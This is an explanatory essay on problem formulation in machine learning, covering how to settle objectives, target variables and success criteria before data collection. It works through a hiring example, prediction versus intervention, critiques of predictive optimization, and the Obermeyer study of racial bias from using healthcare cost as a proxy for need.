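# Specifying Objectives and Success Criteria Before Data Collection in Machine Learning

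## What has to be decided before a model is trained

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from recorded examples instead of a programmer writing it by hand. Banks use such rules to estimate which borrowers will repay, hospitals to pick out patients who need extra care, and websites to decide which posts to show first. Somebody must first decide what the rule should predict and how good its predictions must be before anyone relies on them. Turning an organisation's wishes into a task that a computer can learn is called problem formulation. Practitioners agree that it matters but disagree about whether to do it before they touch the data or while they work with them.

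### A company that wants good employees

Suppose a company wants software to help it hire good employees for its sales team. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use this case to show how much a goal can change when it becomes a prediction task. The employer may have personable applicants in mind, but that quality is hard to define and harder to measure. Sales figures are easier to monitor, so the employer defines a good employee as one with high predicted sales, and the software is built to forecast how much revenue each applicant would bring in.

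In this example, being a good employee is a construct, a quality that people cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and the risk of reoffending as other constructs. Sales figures are a proxy, a measurable quantity that the company uses in place of the construct. They are also the target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. A label is the value of the target variable for one person, so if a past employee sold $240,000 worth of goods in her first year, her label is 240,000. Features are the other recorded details, such as degrees, previous jobs or test scores, that the model uses to make its prediction.

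Data mining, the search for useful patterns in large sets of records, can show which features go with high sales, but not whether the company should aim for high sales. Barocas and Selbst (2015) made this point to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*. Data mining estimates whatever the employer has defined as good. Reasonable people will disagree about that definition, and different definitions can help or hurt different groups of applicants.

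Replacing sales with another measure from personnel records does not remove the difficulty. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness in machine learning, consider performance reviews, which carry over any bias in the managers who wrote them. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) considers past salary, which would build existing gender and racial pay gaps into the definition of quality.

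### Training objective, test score and benefit

The company has records of past employees. It puts most of them into the training data, from which the model learns, and holds the rest back as test data, because a model can do well on cases it has already seen without being any use on new ones. Learning then means adjusting the model to make some number as small or as large as possible. That number is the objective. For predicting sales, a common choice is the average squared error,

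$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2,$$

where $x_i$ stands for the features of employee $i$, $y_i$ for that employee's label, $f(x_i)$ for the model's prediction and $n$ for the number of employees in the training data.

The company, however, does not hire averages. It hires the people at the top of the list. Take an invented case with three people in the test data and one vacancy, with sales in thousands of dollars:

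| | Actual sales | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Second person | 200 | 215 | 160 |
| Third person | 220 | 205 | 230 |

Model A is far better by average squared error, at 150 to Model B's 1,400. But A ranks the second person highest, while B ranks the third highest, and the third sold more. If the company measures success by the sales of the person it would have picked, B is the better model.

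In a guide for managers on HackerNoon, Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, warns against testing a model with its loss function, the formula that training minimises. Engineers may train with a convenient standard formula as long as it moves in roughly the same direction as the measure the business cares about, but they should test with the business's own measure. *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers written by Zinkevich and published by Google, makes a similar distinction between a metric, which is any number that people care about, and an objective, which is a metric that the algorithm is designed to optimise.

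A good score on test data does not show that the company will end up with better staff. One reason is that the labels can be misleading. Suppose managers have long given the richest sales territories to men. Women's recorded sales are then lower in both the training and test data, so a model that learns to predict lower sales for women scores well. Passi and Barocas say that when training and test data contain the same mislabelling, there is no way to know when the model is making mistakes. That is true of someone who has only those data, but someone who knew how managers assigned the territories could spot the problem. Another reason is that the company has sales figures only for people it hired. If it used to turn away a certain kind of applicant, the test data contain little evidence of how such applicants would have done.

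A model's benefit has to appear in real outcomes, such as higher sales among new hires than the old way of hiring would have produced. Google's *Measuring success*, a page on planning projects, separates business metrics such as revenue from model metrics, and tells teams to define both before they start. A success criterion joins a measure to the value it must reach, as in "New hires must outsell last year's intake by five per cent." "The model should be accurate" sets no such value. A careful company would also adjust the sales comparison for differences in the market between the two years. It might add a guardrail, a measure that it does not try to optimise but that must not get worse than a stated limit, such as the share of new staff who resign within a year.

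### The idea of settling the question first

A team can specify first, settling the goal, the target variable, the success criteria and the data it needs before gathering data and training a model. Or it can optimise first, training a model on whichever column of the existing personnel database looks promising and working out afterwards what the result is useful for.

The advice to specify objectives first predates the current enthusiasm for machine learning. In 1989 researchers held the first workshop on "knowledge discovery in databases", a name they chose to stress that the product was knowledge, not the running of an algorithm. Their field had a bad reputation among statisticians, who had used "data mining" as a term of abuse since the 1960s because anyone who searches a data set for long enough, even a random one, will find patterns that look significant. *From Data Mining to Knowledge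 Discovery in Databases* (Fayyad, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Smyth, 1996) divides the whole process into nine steps. The first is to understand the field of application and identify the goal from the customer's point of view. The search for patterns, on which most earlier research had concentrated, is the seventh step.

Industry soon produced its own version. In late 1996, Daimler-Benz, the software firm ISL (later part of SPSS) and the computer maker NCR conceived a standard method that anyone could use. With funding from the European Commission, they and a fourth partner, the Dutch insurer OHRA, developed the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (CRISP-DM). *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000) divides a project into six phases: business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment.

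Business understanding is the phase most relevant to specification. In this phase, the analyst finds out what the customer really wants to accomplish, takes stock of people, data and constraints, translates the business goal into a technical one and writes a project plan. The guide warns that skipping the first of these tasks may mean spending a great deal of effort on "the right answers to the wrong questions". In its example of the translation, a firm wants to increase catalogue sales to existing customers, and the technical goal is to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given three years of purchases, some demographic facts and the price. The two goals have separate success criteria, so a model can meet the technical criteria, such as a certain accuracy, and still fail the business ones. If a criterion is subjective, such as whether the results give useful insights, the plan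 must name the person who will judge it.

The guide hardly explains how to get from the business goal to the technical one. Passi and Barocas call this conversion "underspecified in the extreme", and the catalogue example supports their view. A firm that wants customers to buy more might do better to predict which of them a catalogue would sway than to predict how much each will buy anyway.

The CRISP-DM guide expects teams to revisit the goals they set at the start. Chapman and colleagues drew its six phases as a ring, with arrows running forwards and backwards between them and an outer circle to show that a finished project raises new questions for the next. They say that moving back and forth is always required, and that the team should review and update the project plan at the end of every phase. CRISP-ML(Q), a later adaptation for machine learning, merges the first two phases into one.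 The objection that real projects are never linear therefore doesn't apply to CRISP-DM. The harder question is how to stop a team that may revise its goal after every phase from changing it to suit whatever model it has.

The guide's evidence is experience. The partners tried the method on live projects at Mercedes-Benz and OHRA and then with their own customers, and more than 200 members of a special interest group commented on drafts. This is a respectable basis for a checklist, but the guide does not compare projects that specified objectives and success criteria first with projects that did not. The foreword also acknowledges that suppliers wanted to show prospective customers that data mining was a mature business.

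### Kozyrkov's version, and an objection from the same company

In *The First Step In AI Might Surprise You*, Kozyrkov (2020) restates the idea for managers who have never heard of CRISP-DM. She observes that people start where they feel comfortable. Researchers start with an algorithm, data scientists with the data, and executives by hiring someone with a doctorate and hoping it works out. She wants them to think about outputs first, then inputs, then algorithms. She gives the job of defining success to a "decision-maker", who needs to understand the business but doesn't need training in machine learning.

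In her longer guide on HackerNoon, she says the decision-maker should first imagine that the system already works and ask whether it would be worth having. Discussion of inputs has to wait, partly because engineers can spend hours arguing over whether a variable is a good input for predicting *y* without noticing that they have accepted that *y* is worth predicting. The decision-maker should then describe what right answers and mistakes look like, quickly check that relevant data exist or will soon exist (without analysing them), judge how bad each kind of mistake is, and define the population of cases on which the system must work.

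The last decision is the minimum performance below which the company will not launch, and Kozyrkov wants this fixed before the team exists. People grow attached to what they have worked on, so a team that has achieved 12 per cent accuracy will start to wonder whether 10 per cent was a sensible minimum all along. She also warns against setting the minimum too high. It should be the least the business can accept, because a stricter one would reject imperfect systems that were still worth having. She argues from experience and well-known biases, without data on projects. Her argument about people lowering the minimum later seems the strongest, since it requires only that the decision-maker be less invested at the outset than later, not that they be wise at the outset.

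In Google's engineering guide, Zinkevich tells engineers not to overthink their first objective, because a team often does not know its true one. The team thinks it does, then wants to change it after looking at the data and comparing the old and new systems side by side. Team members may also disagree about the true objective, and there may not be one. He recommends choosing something simple that engineers can observe and trace to the system's action, such as whether a user clicked a link. Early on, he says, most of the numbers a team cares about will rise together anyway.

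The two positions are closer than they sound. Zinkevich wants metrics in place before anyone formalises what the system will do, and Kozyrkov tells people who don't know what they want to explore their data first and come back to machine learning later. They differ on whether a team may train and launch a system on an objective it expects to revise. That probably depends on how soon the team can discover mistakes and how easily it can undo them. A team running a website sees clicks within minutes and can replace the model next quarter. The hiring company waits a year for first-year sales, and it never learns how the people it rejected would have done.

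### Data made to order and data inherited

Specifying objectives before collecting data is closer to routine in the social sciences, because researchers there often produce their own data. *The worst of both worlds* (2022) describes social psychologists as starting from a hypothesis and designing a procedure, typically a controlled experiment, to gather data that will test it. Machine-learning researchers more often compete on a benchmark that comes with a dataset and a scoring rule. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) calls the social scientists' approach top-down. For example, a researcher who wants to measure mathematical proficiency designs a test before there are any scores. Data scientists usually work from the bottom up, using records collected for another purpose.

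The 1990s process models call for setting objectives first, but this mostly means before analysis rather than before data collection. The "target data set" of Fayyad and colleagues is selected from an existing database, and Chapman and colleagues have the analyst list the available data before setting the technical goal. A psychologist in the hiring company's position might define selling ability, devise a role-play exercise to measure it and try the exercise out on current staff. The company instead starts with its payroll and sales records and narrows its definition of a good employee to what they contain.

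Inherited records can mislead even when they are accurate. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case that Human Rights Watch reported from Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system added up a claimant's wages over a one-month window that began when the person applied. Someone who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could have both payments fall into one window, wrongly appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose money they needed.

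Designing an instrument takes time and money, though, and the data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed sometimes found good solutions in old records that they would hardly have planned from above. Either way, somebody has to make the same decisions, on purpose or by default. A specification puts them in writing. For the hiring company it would have to settle:

- who has the final say over the project, and which decision the predictions will inform (whom to interview, for instance, or whom to hire);
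- what the company wants, in ordinary words, and which construct that refers to;
- which recorded quantity the model will predict, where its labels come from, and why anyone should believe that it tracks the construct;
- which people the system must work for, including kinds of applicant whom the company has rarely hired;
- how bad it is to turn away a strong applicant, compared with interviewing a weak one;
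- what result on test data, and what later change in the sales team, would count as success;
- which guardrails apply, such as a limit on resignations or on differences in selection rates between groups;
- what data the project needs, whether they exist, and which features the company will actually have when an application arrives;
- who may change any of these answers, at what point, and with what written reason.

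## Naming the decision the model will serve

Before the hiring company chooses what to predict, it should identify who will act on the predictions and what that person can do. Suppose a recruiter receives 400 applications and has time for 40 interviews. She can invite an applicant, reject one or put one on a waiting list. She currently reads applications in the order they arrive and stops when her interview slots are full. The model would be worth having if the people she hired with it outsold those she would have hired without it. Writing this down makes some problems easy to see. Even a perfect sales forecast is useless if it arrives after the invitations have gone out, and the recruiter doesn't need a model to stop favouring early applicants, because she could draw 40 names at random.

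### Google's procedure

In *Understand the problem*, a page for developers, Google advises teams to start by stating their goal without mentioning machine learning. They then improve their current method, or try a rule of thumb if they have none, and use the result as a benchmark. For example, a call centre could estimate callers' waiting times by dividing the number of people on hold by the number of staff and multiplying by ten minutes. A model has to beat that estimate by enough to justify the cost of maintaining it. Google also tells teams that a prediction has no value unless the product can turn it into an action that helps users.

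Google's *Framing an ML problem* explains how to turn a goal into a prediction task. The team states the ideal outcome and what the model should do to help achieve it, chooses the kind of output, and defines success. For a weather app, the outcome is that users know how much rain will fall in the next six hours, the output is an amount of rain, and success means that people open the rain feature 50 per cent more often. Google keeps this measure separate from evaluation metrics such as accuracy.

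The model's output should also fit the action it will inform. Google gives the example of a service that caches popular videos so it can deliver them quickly, but leaves out any video it expects to get fewer than 30 views. If a video will get exactly 30 views, forecasts of 28 and 32 are equally wrong by the usual measure of error, but only the forecast of 32 leads the service to cache the video. Google advises teams to predict the decision itself when the cut-offs are fixed, and the number of views when the cut-offs will change.

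A team can follow all this and still fail to measure its goal. In Google's video app, the ideal outcome is to recommend useful videos, the model predicts clicks, and the app succeeds if people spend 20 per cent more time on the site. Google warns that predicting clicks rewards clickbait. But time on the site doesn't measure usefulness either, so the team might never learn whether anyone found the videos useful.

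### When the people at highest risk are the wrong people to help

Suppose the hiring company is also losing too many of its sales staff. It can afford mentors for 100 of its 300 employees, and it trains a model to predict who will resign within a year. The model sorts the staff into three groups of 100 and correctly predicts each group's resignation rate. The numbers are invented.

| Group of 100 | Resign without mentors | Resign with mentors | Resignations prevented |
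|---|---|---|---|
| Planning to move away | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| Struggling with the job | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Settled | 10 | 8 | 2 |

If the company gives its mentors to the group at highest risk, it keeps two people who would otherwise have left. If it gives them to the struggling group, it keeps 20. Assigning mentors at random would keep eight on average, so the company does worse with an accurate risk ranking than with no model, because it needed to predict whose decision a mentor would change rather than who would leave.

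Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, set out this difference in the notation of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what an action changes. Let $Y(0)$ be what happens to a person without the intervention and $Y(1)$ what happens with it, counting a resignation as 1 and staying as 0. Let $X$ stand for what the company knows about the employee. Targeting by risk means ranking people by

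$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid X],$$

the expected outcome if nobody intervenes. Targeting by effect, for a bad outcome such as resignation, means ranking them by

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(0)-Y(1)\mid X].$$

For the struggling group the risk is 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2.

Each employee either had a mentor that year or didn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. The company could estimate the effect of mentoring by assigning mentors at random. It could also use old records, but only if it assumes they include everything that influenced both who got a mentor and who stayed. The risk of leaving is much easier to estimate, which helps explain why so many organisations settle for it.

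Real programmes have the same problem. Liu and colleagues describe an American scheme that scored unemployed people from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to claim benefits, and required those with high scores to attend employment and training services. A 2003 study by Black and colleagues found that the scheme's forecasts improved on earlier models from other states. Yet the predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025), a field study, examines whether outreach does more for people at high, medium or lower risk of returning to jail. The researchers count everyone the model selected, including people the outreach team never contacted, since the programme bears the cost of trying to reach them too.

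Sometimes a decision-maker only needs to predict risk. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only has to know whether it will rain, because the umbrella will keep them dry if it does and carrying it doesn't affect the weather. Liu and colleagues take this example from Kleinberg and colleagues and suggest that preventing homelessness in Los Angeles might be a similar case. If a large cash payment keeps almost anyone housed, the county only has to predict who is about to lose their home.

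### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) include the gap between prediction and intervention in a much broader argument. They define predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict an individual's future outcome, then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight that were widespread and had serious consequences.

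| System | Decision it informs |
|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether to release a defendant before trial, or on what bail |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether to investigate a family for child maltreatment |
| HireVue | Whether to hire an applicant or offer another interview |
| EAB Navigate | Which students to help so that they don't drop out |
| Upstart | Whether to lend to someone, and at what rate |
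| Facebook's suicide prediction | Whether to request a welfare check |
| Optum ImpactPro | Which patients to put in a programme for high-risk cases |
| Velogica | Whether to offer life insurance, and at what price |

Wang and colleagues list seven recurring flaws:

- Good predictions may not lead to good decisions. A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, in which case tutoring won't keep her.
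- The target variable differs from what the decision-maker cares about, as when courts want to know about crime and developers have records of arrests.
- The training data differ from the cases the system meets in use. Developers built one pre-trial tool from 1.5 million cases, but some places that use it have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending found in those data, so its risk categories lead to too many detentions.
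- Social outcomes are hard to predict. In one large test, models with thousands of facts about each child did about as well as simple formulas with a few variables.
- Errors fall unevenly on different groups. If reoffending is more common in one group than another, an imperfect score that means the same thing for both will wrongly flag their members at different rates.
- Proper appeals use up the time that automation was supposed to save. In the Netherlands, an automated system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and they had little means of contesting it.
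- People adapt. A proposed score for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant, which gave people with kidney disease a reason not to look after their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed young would rank higher.

They report evidence for all seven flaws in all eight systems. For Velogica, however, all the evidence is partial or circumstantial, which can mean it comes from research on a similar product or from their own analysis. They blame developers' secrecy for many such gaps. The complaint is fair, but secrecy is weak evidence that a product fails.

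They conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until the developer shows otherwise, and they supply 27 questions for the developer to answer. They are more lenient when the stakes are low, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday. For serious decisions, their alternatives include simple published categories and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

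### Better than what?

Wang and colleagues mostly compare these systems with what their developers promised. People who defend prediction compare it with the human judgement it would replace, which gives them a strong case. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes a century of evidence, beginning with parole studies in the 1920s, for the psychologist Paul Meehl's claim that statistical rules predict better than experts. Recht limits the claim to cases where there are only a few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and people judge the decisions only on average. A court that owes each defendant a fair hearing can't fully accept the last condition.

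In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) compare judges' decisions with an algorithm's and estimate the savings in dollars. Judges in New York City jailed about 10 per cent of defendants who posed almost no risk, but released nearly half of some with a predicted chance of failure as high as 80 per cent. In a simulation, following an algorithm instead allowed up to 40 per cent fewer detentions with no rise in crime or missed court dates. Ludwig and colleagues estimate 1,000 fewer detentions and $34.5 million in savings a year if judges who used the algorithm achieved only a quarter of that benefit. They want more research before governments expand such systems, because old cases can't show how judges will respond to a new tool. They also limit their claim to carefully built algorithms that match policymakers' objectives, which assumes that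 someone has already defined the decision correctly.

Bail suits their argument unusually well because jail prevents a missed court date almost by definition, so the defendants most likely to miss court are also the ones whose absence jail would prevent. But if a court uses the same score to assign electronic tags, the defendants with the highest scores may not be the ones for whom a tag makes the most difference. In data from Cook County, Illinois, Liu and colleagues found that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more for riskier defendants, but that the effect varied considerably by race. A project that starts by asking whom to detain may also overlook cheaper actions. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that reminding defendants of their court dates makes them more likely to turn up.

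Kleinberg and colleagues proposed predicting which hip and knee replacement patients would die within a year of surgery, too soon to benefit much from it. Giving the places of the riskiest 10 per cent to other patients would avert 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived longer than a year. Wang and colleagues object that this gets about 80 per cent of the decisions wrong. That seems too harsh if operations are scarce, since each place goes to someone else who needs it. But to tell whether the exchange is worthwhile, a hospital has to know how much each patient would gain from surgery, which a forecast of deaths doesn't provide.

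Instead of using a model, a team may also be able to help whole schools or neighbourhoods. In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues found that predicting each pupil's risk of dropping out did not improve on targeting at a broader scale. In contrast, *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025) models a highly segregated city and finds that targeting individuals still has considerable value there. According to *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026), theoretical work by Shirali and colleagues favours individual targeting only when budgets are large and inequality between units is low. A team can check its budget and the level of inequality before training a model.

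### Questions to answer before opening the data

Many checklists cover what a team must do before releasing a model but take the release itself for granted. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) want teams to ask whether a model is appropriate at all. They sketch questions for this purpose and try them on a child-abuse hotline, where a call worker decides which reports to investigate.

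The team starts by describing that decision, what comes before and after it, and what would make it a success. Next, the team imagines an oracle that can answer anything about the future and writes down what the team would ask it. For the hotline, the sample question is whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year. The team then compares this with the outcomes on record, such as another call to the hotline or the child's removal from home. The team also asks whether the recorded outcome is a good measure of the construct, whether each feature is plausibly linked to the outcome, and whether the people in the data resemble those the system will be used on.

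The team must also state how the decision affects the outcome. Suppose an investigation gets a family help that keeps the child safe. A model trained on that record rates such families as low-risk and recommends leaving the next one alone. The sample question for the oracle is therefore too imprecise, because the call worker needs to know what will happen both if the agency investigates and if it doesn't. Coston and colleagues present their questions as an outline that still needs testing with practitioners.

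Liu and colleagues would also have the people involved discuss goals, success criteria and risks before anyone looks at data. But by their own argument, discussion has limits. It cannot establish whether mentors help struggling employees more than those about to move, so a team may have to specify the decision, run a small trial of mentoring, and only then decide what to predict.

### When people want different things

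An unemployment office could offer training to the people it would help most, or to those facing the longest time out of work. Liu and colleagues see good reasons for either choice. More data could show how many fewer people would find jobs if the office put the worst-off first, but not how large a loss is acceptable.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) takes the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, two options matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they aren't exactly equal either. Chang calls this relation parity. She was writing about one person weighing options, whereas Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups with different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political.

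Kozyrkov would have a decision-maker define success. Dobbe and colleagues want the people a system affects to help decide whom it serves, who runs it and how to judge it. They recognise that inclusion conflicts with resolution, because a project needs enough voices to be legitimate but must also end with requirements that somebody can carry out. They propose settling in advance any disagreement that would prevent the system from working, leaving other disagreements for those affected to take up later, and keeping channels for dissent open throughout. If people still can't agree, not building the system must remain an option.

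This barely addresses whose view prevails when time runs out. A workable compromise is to give one person the final say and require them to record each objection and its outcome. It also helps if outsiders can understand the rule they are arguing about. Wang and colleagues give the example of early COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, where officials ranked broad groups instead of scoring individuals by their predicted risk of death. Health workers came near the front partly because of their exposure and partly as a reward for it, and the public could debate whether that was right.

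### Signs that a project should stop here

Any of these is a good reason not to go on to choosing a target variable:

- Nobody can name a person who would act differently because of the output. In a large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended the employment programme with the greatest estimated benefit.
- The organisation can't afford the action that would help, or has no authority to take it.
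- A rule of thumb, a lottery or a better-run version of current practice would do nearly as well.
- Even perfect predictions would not produce the result the organisation wants. Google has a category for models that are "not good enough, and never will be", and a team can sometimes spot one by imagining that the model is already flawless.
- Nobody knows whether the action works, or for whom, and nobody is willing to find out. A trial of the action should then come before any model.
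- The people affected still reject the goal after a real chance to change it, and nobody with legitimate authority will answer for overruling them.

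## Choosing the target variable

Once a team knows which decision its model will inform, it has to choose a target variable, which is hard even for people with training. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which 37 students, all of whom had taken at least one machine learning course, defined prediction tasks for fields such as lending and policing. The lending team chose to assess "creditworthiness", which no record contains. On the organ transplant team, some students wanted to decide who should receive an organ, while others wanted to predict who would receive one at a given hospital. A model can learn to predict who would receive an organ from hospital records, but if the hospital has been passing over patients who should have received one, the model will learn to pass over them too.

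A team makes an assumption at every step in turning the quality it cares about into a column of data. A bank that wants reliable borrowers may decide to predict default. But as Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, the bank must still decide how many months of missed payments count as default. Small choices like this can change who gets a loan, and a bad one can go unnoticed for years because the model appears to work.

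### Health need measured in dollars

Many American health systems run programmes that offer patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so health systems use commercial software to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools, using data from a large academic hospital. The data covered 2013 to 2015 and included the software's inputs and scores, as well as the medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients, all insured.

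The hospital wanted to enrol the patients who would benefit most. It assumed these were the patients with the greatest need, which may be wrong for the same reason that mentors may not help the employees most likely to resign. The developer used cost as a proxy for need. The software used one year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the next year. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

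Black and White patients to whom the software gave the same score went on to have similar healthcare costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 per cent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores were therefore well calibrated for cost across both races, and an audit that checked only the cost predictions would have found little sign of bias.

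Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the patients' health and found that, at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than those with the same illnesses. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Earlier research suggests several reasons for the lower overall spending, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes to Black patients. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, software that predicted spending accurately was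 bound to underestimate Black patients' need.

To see how much this affected enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This shows how large the gap was, but it doesn't forecast what a better model would select, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year, which a model would have to predict. It also never moved a sick White patient up from below the cut-off.

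### Why more testing would not have helped

Suppose two patients are equally ill, but next year the hospital will spend $10,000 on one and $8,200 on the other, who has trouble getting to appointments. A model that predicts cost perfectly would have zero error on test data, yet it would rank the first patient as needier.

The test data have the same flaw as the training data, as with the sales territories in the hiring example, so a larger test set would only make the estimate of the error in predicting cost more precise. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had separate information about health from diagnoses and laboratory results.

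### The same patients with three different targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own, using the same inputs and method but a different target variable for each: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. For each model, the table describes the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores in data held back from training.

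| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those chosen. The hospital would have given up little, because the patients chosen by chronic conditions accounted for almost as much avoidable cost as those chosen by total cost. Avoidable cost is closer to what a hospital can hope to save, since these programmes mainly prevent medical crises while raising spending on primary care and help at home.

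Neither alternative is a pure measure of need. A chronic condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, so a person who rarely sees a doctor may look healthier than they are. If underdiagnosis is more common among Black patients, the true gap is wider than the recorded one. Emergency visits are ambiguous, since some people go because they are gravely ill and others because they have no regular doctor.

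The hospital's doctors could use their own judgement about enrolment, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. Together with Obermeyer and colleagues, it tried a new target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Some of that improvement was probably built in, because the new target included health and the excess was measured by counting illnesses. Laboratory results would have been a more independent check. Still, they changed only the label, without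 inventing a new algorithm or adjusting the scores by race.

### Cost and the kinds of construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach borrow social science checks that a team can apply to a target before relying on it. The first is reliability, which means getting the same answer twice when nothing has changed. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a model of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next. Annual cost can also swing, because a hip replacement makes a patient expensive for one year even if she needs no more help than usual in the next.

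Coston and colleagues also describe seven kinds of construct validity, each a matter of degree, because a reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Cost does well on the easiest kind, face validity, which only requires that the results look plausible, since sick people generally cost more to treat. They compare this check to a statistical test in which only a rejection is informative, because an implausible measure is wrong but a plausible one may be too.

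A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. When the meaning of a construct is disputed, people have to say which meaning they intend, as the developers of these tools did by equating benefit with need. Cost falls short as a measure of need because it reflects access to care as well as health. The way a measure combines its parts should also match the construct, but total cost treats a dollar of dialysis and a dollar of planned surgery as signs of equal need.

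To check convergent validity, a team compares its measure with an already validated measure of the same construct. Cost would correlate well in such a comparison, because across all patients it rises with the number of chronic illnesses. Jacobs and Wallach warn against comparing a measure with another that has the same flaw. The Society of Actuaries did something similar when it evaluated ten widely used risk tools, including the one at Obermeyer's hospital, by how accurately they predicted cost. A tool could have ranked first in that evaluation and still estimated need poorly.

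Discriminant validity means that a measure does not pick up constructs it isn't meant to. Psychologists have struggled to show this for tests of social intelligence, because the results correlate so highly with mental alertness. Jacobs and Wallach see a failure of discriminant validity in the fact that only 18 per cent of the patients the software identified were Black. That is weak evidence on its own, since Black patients made up about 12 per cent of the sample. The $1,801 gap in cost is much better evidence, because it shows that cost varied with race even among people with the same number of illnesses, so cost must have been measuring something besides illness.

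A measure has predictive validity if it predicts related things that were not used to construct it, which is different from predicting held-out values of the same label. Patients with higher predicted costs tended to be in worse health, but Black patients were in worse health on average than White patients with the same predicted cost. A measure has hypothesis validity if it supports what researchers already have good reason to believe about the construct, such as that Black Americans are in worse health on average. In Obermeyer's sample, Black patients cost 12 per cent more than White patients but had 58 per cent more active chronic illnesses, so cost reflects the direction of the difference in health but badly understates its size.

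Consequential validity concerns what happens when people act on the measure. Here, sicker Black patients lost places to healthier White ones, and a programme meant to improve health added to an existing inequality.

The flaws of health care cost as a target variable show up when an evaluator compares Black and White patients who are equally ill, or who have equal scores. An evaluator in a hurry could easily skip these comparisons and check only that cost is plausible, rises with illness, and predicts poor health, all of which are true.

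### Would an ordinary validity check have passed cost?

Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that a conventional evaluation would have accepted cost as a reliable measure of "use" and approved the model. They propose also reviewing whether the construct is the ethically right one, where the data came from, whether the original permissions cover the new purpose, and whether the communities concerned have any say.

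They change the construct halfway through their argument. Cost is a good measure of how much care people use, and a validity check would confirm this. But the programme was for people in need, and Jacobs and Wallach needed only standard questions about validity to explain why cost is a poor measure of need. They already had Obermeyer's results, so their analysis doesn't prove that a reviewer would have spotted the problem beforehand.

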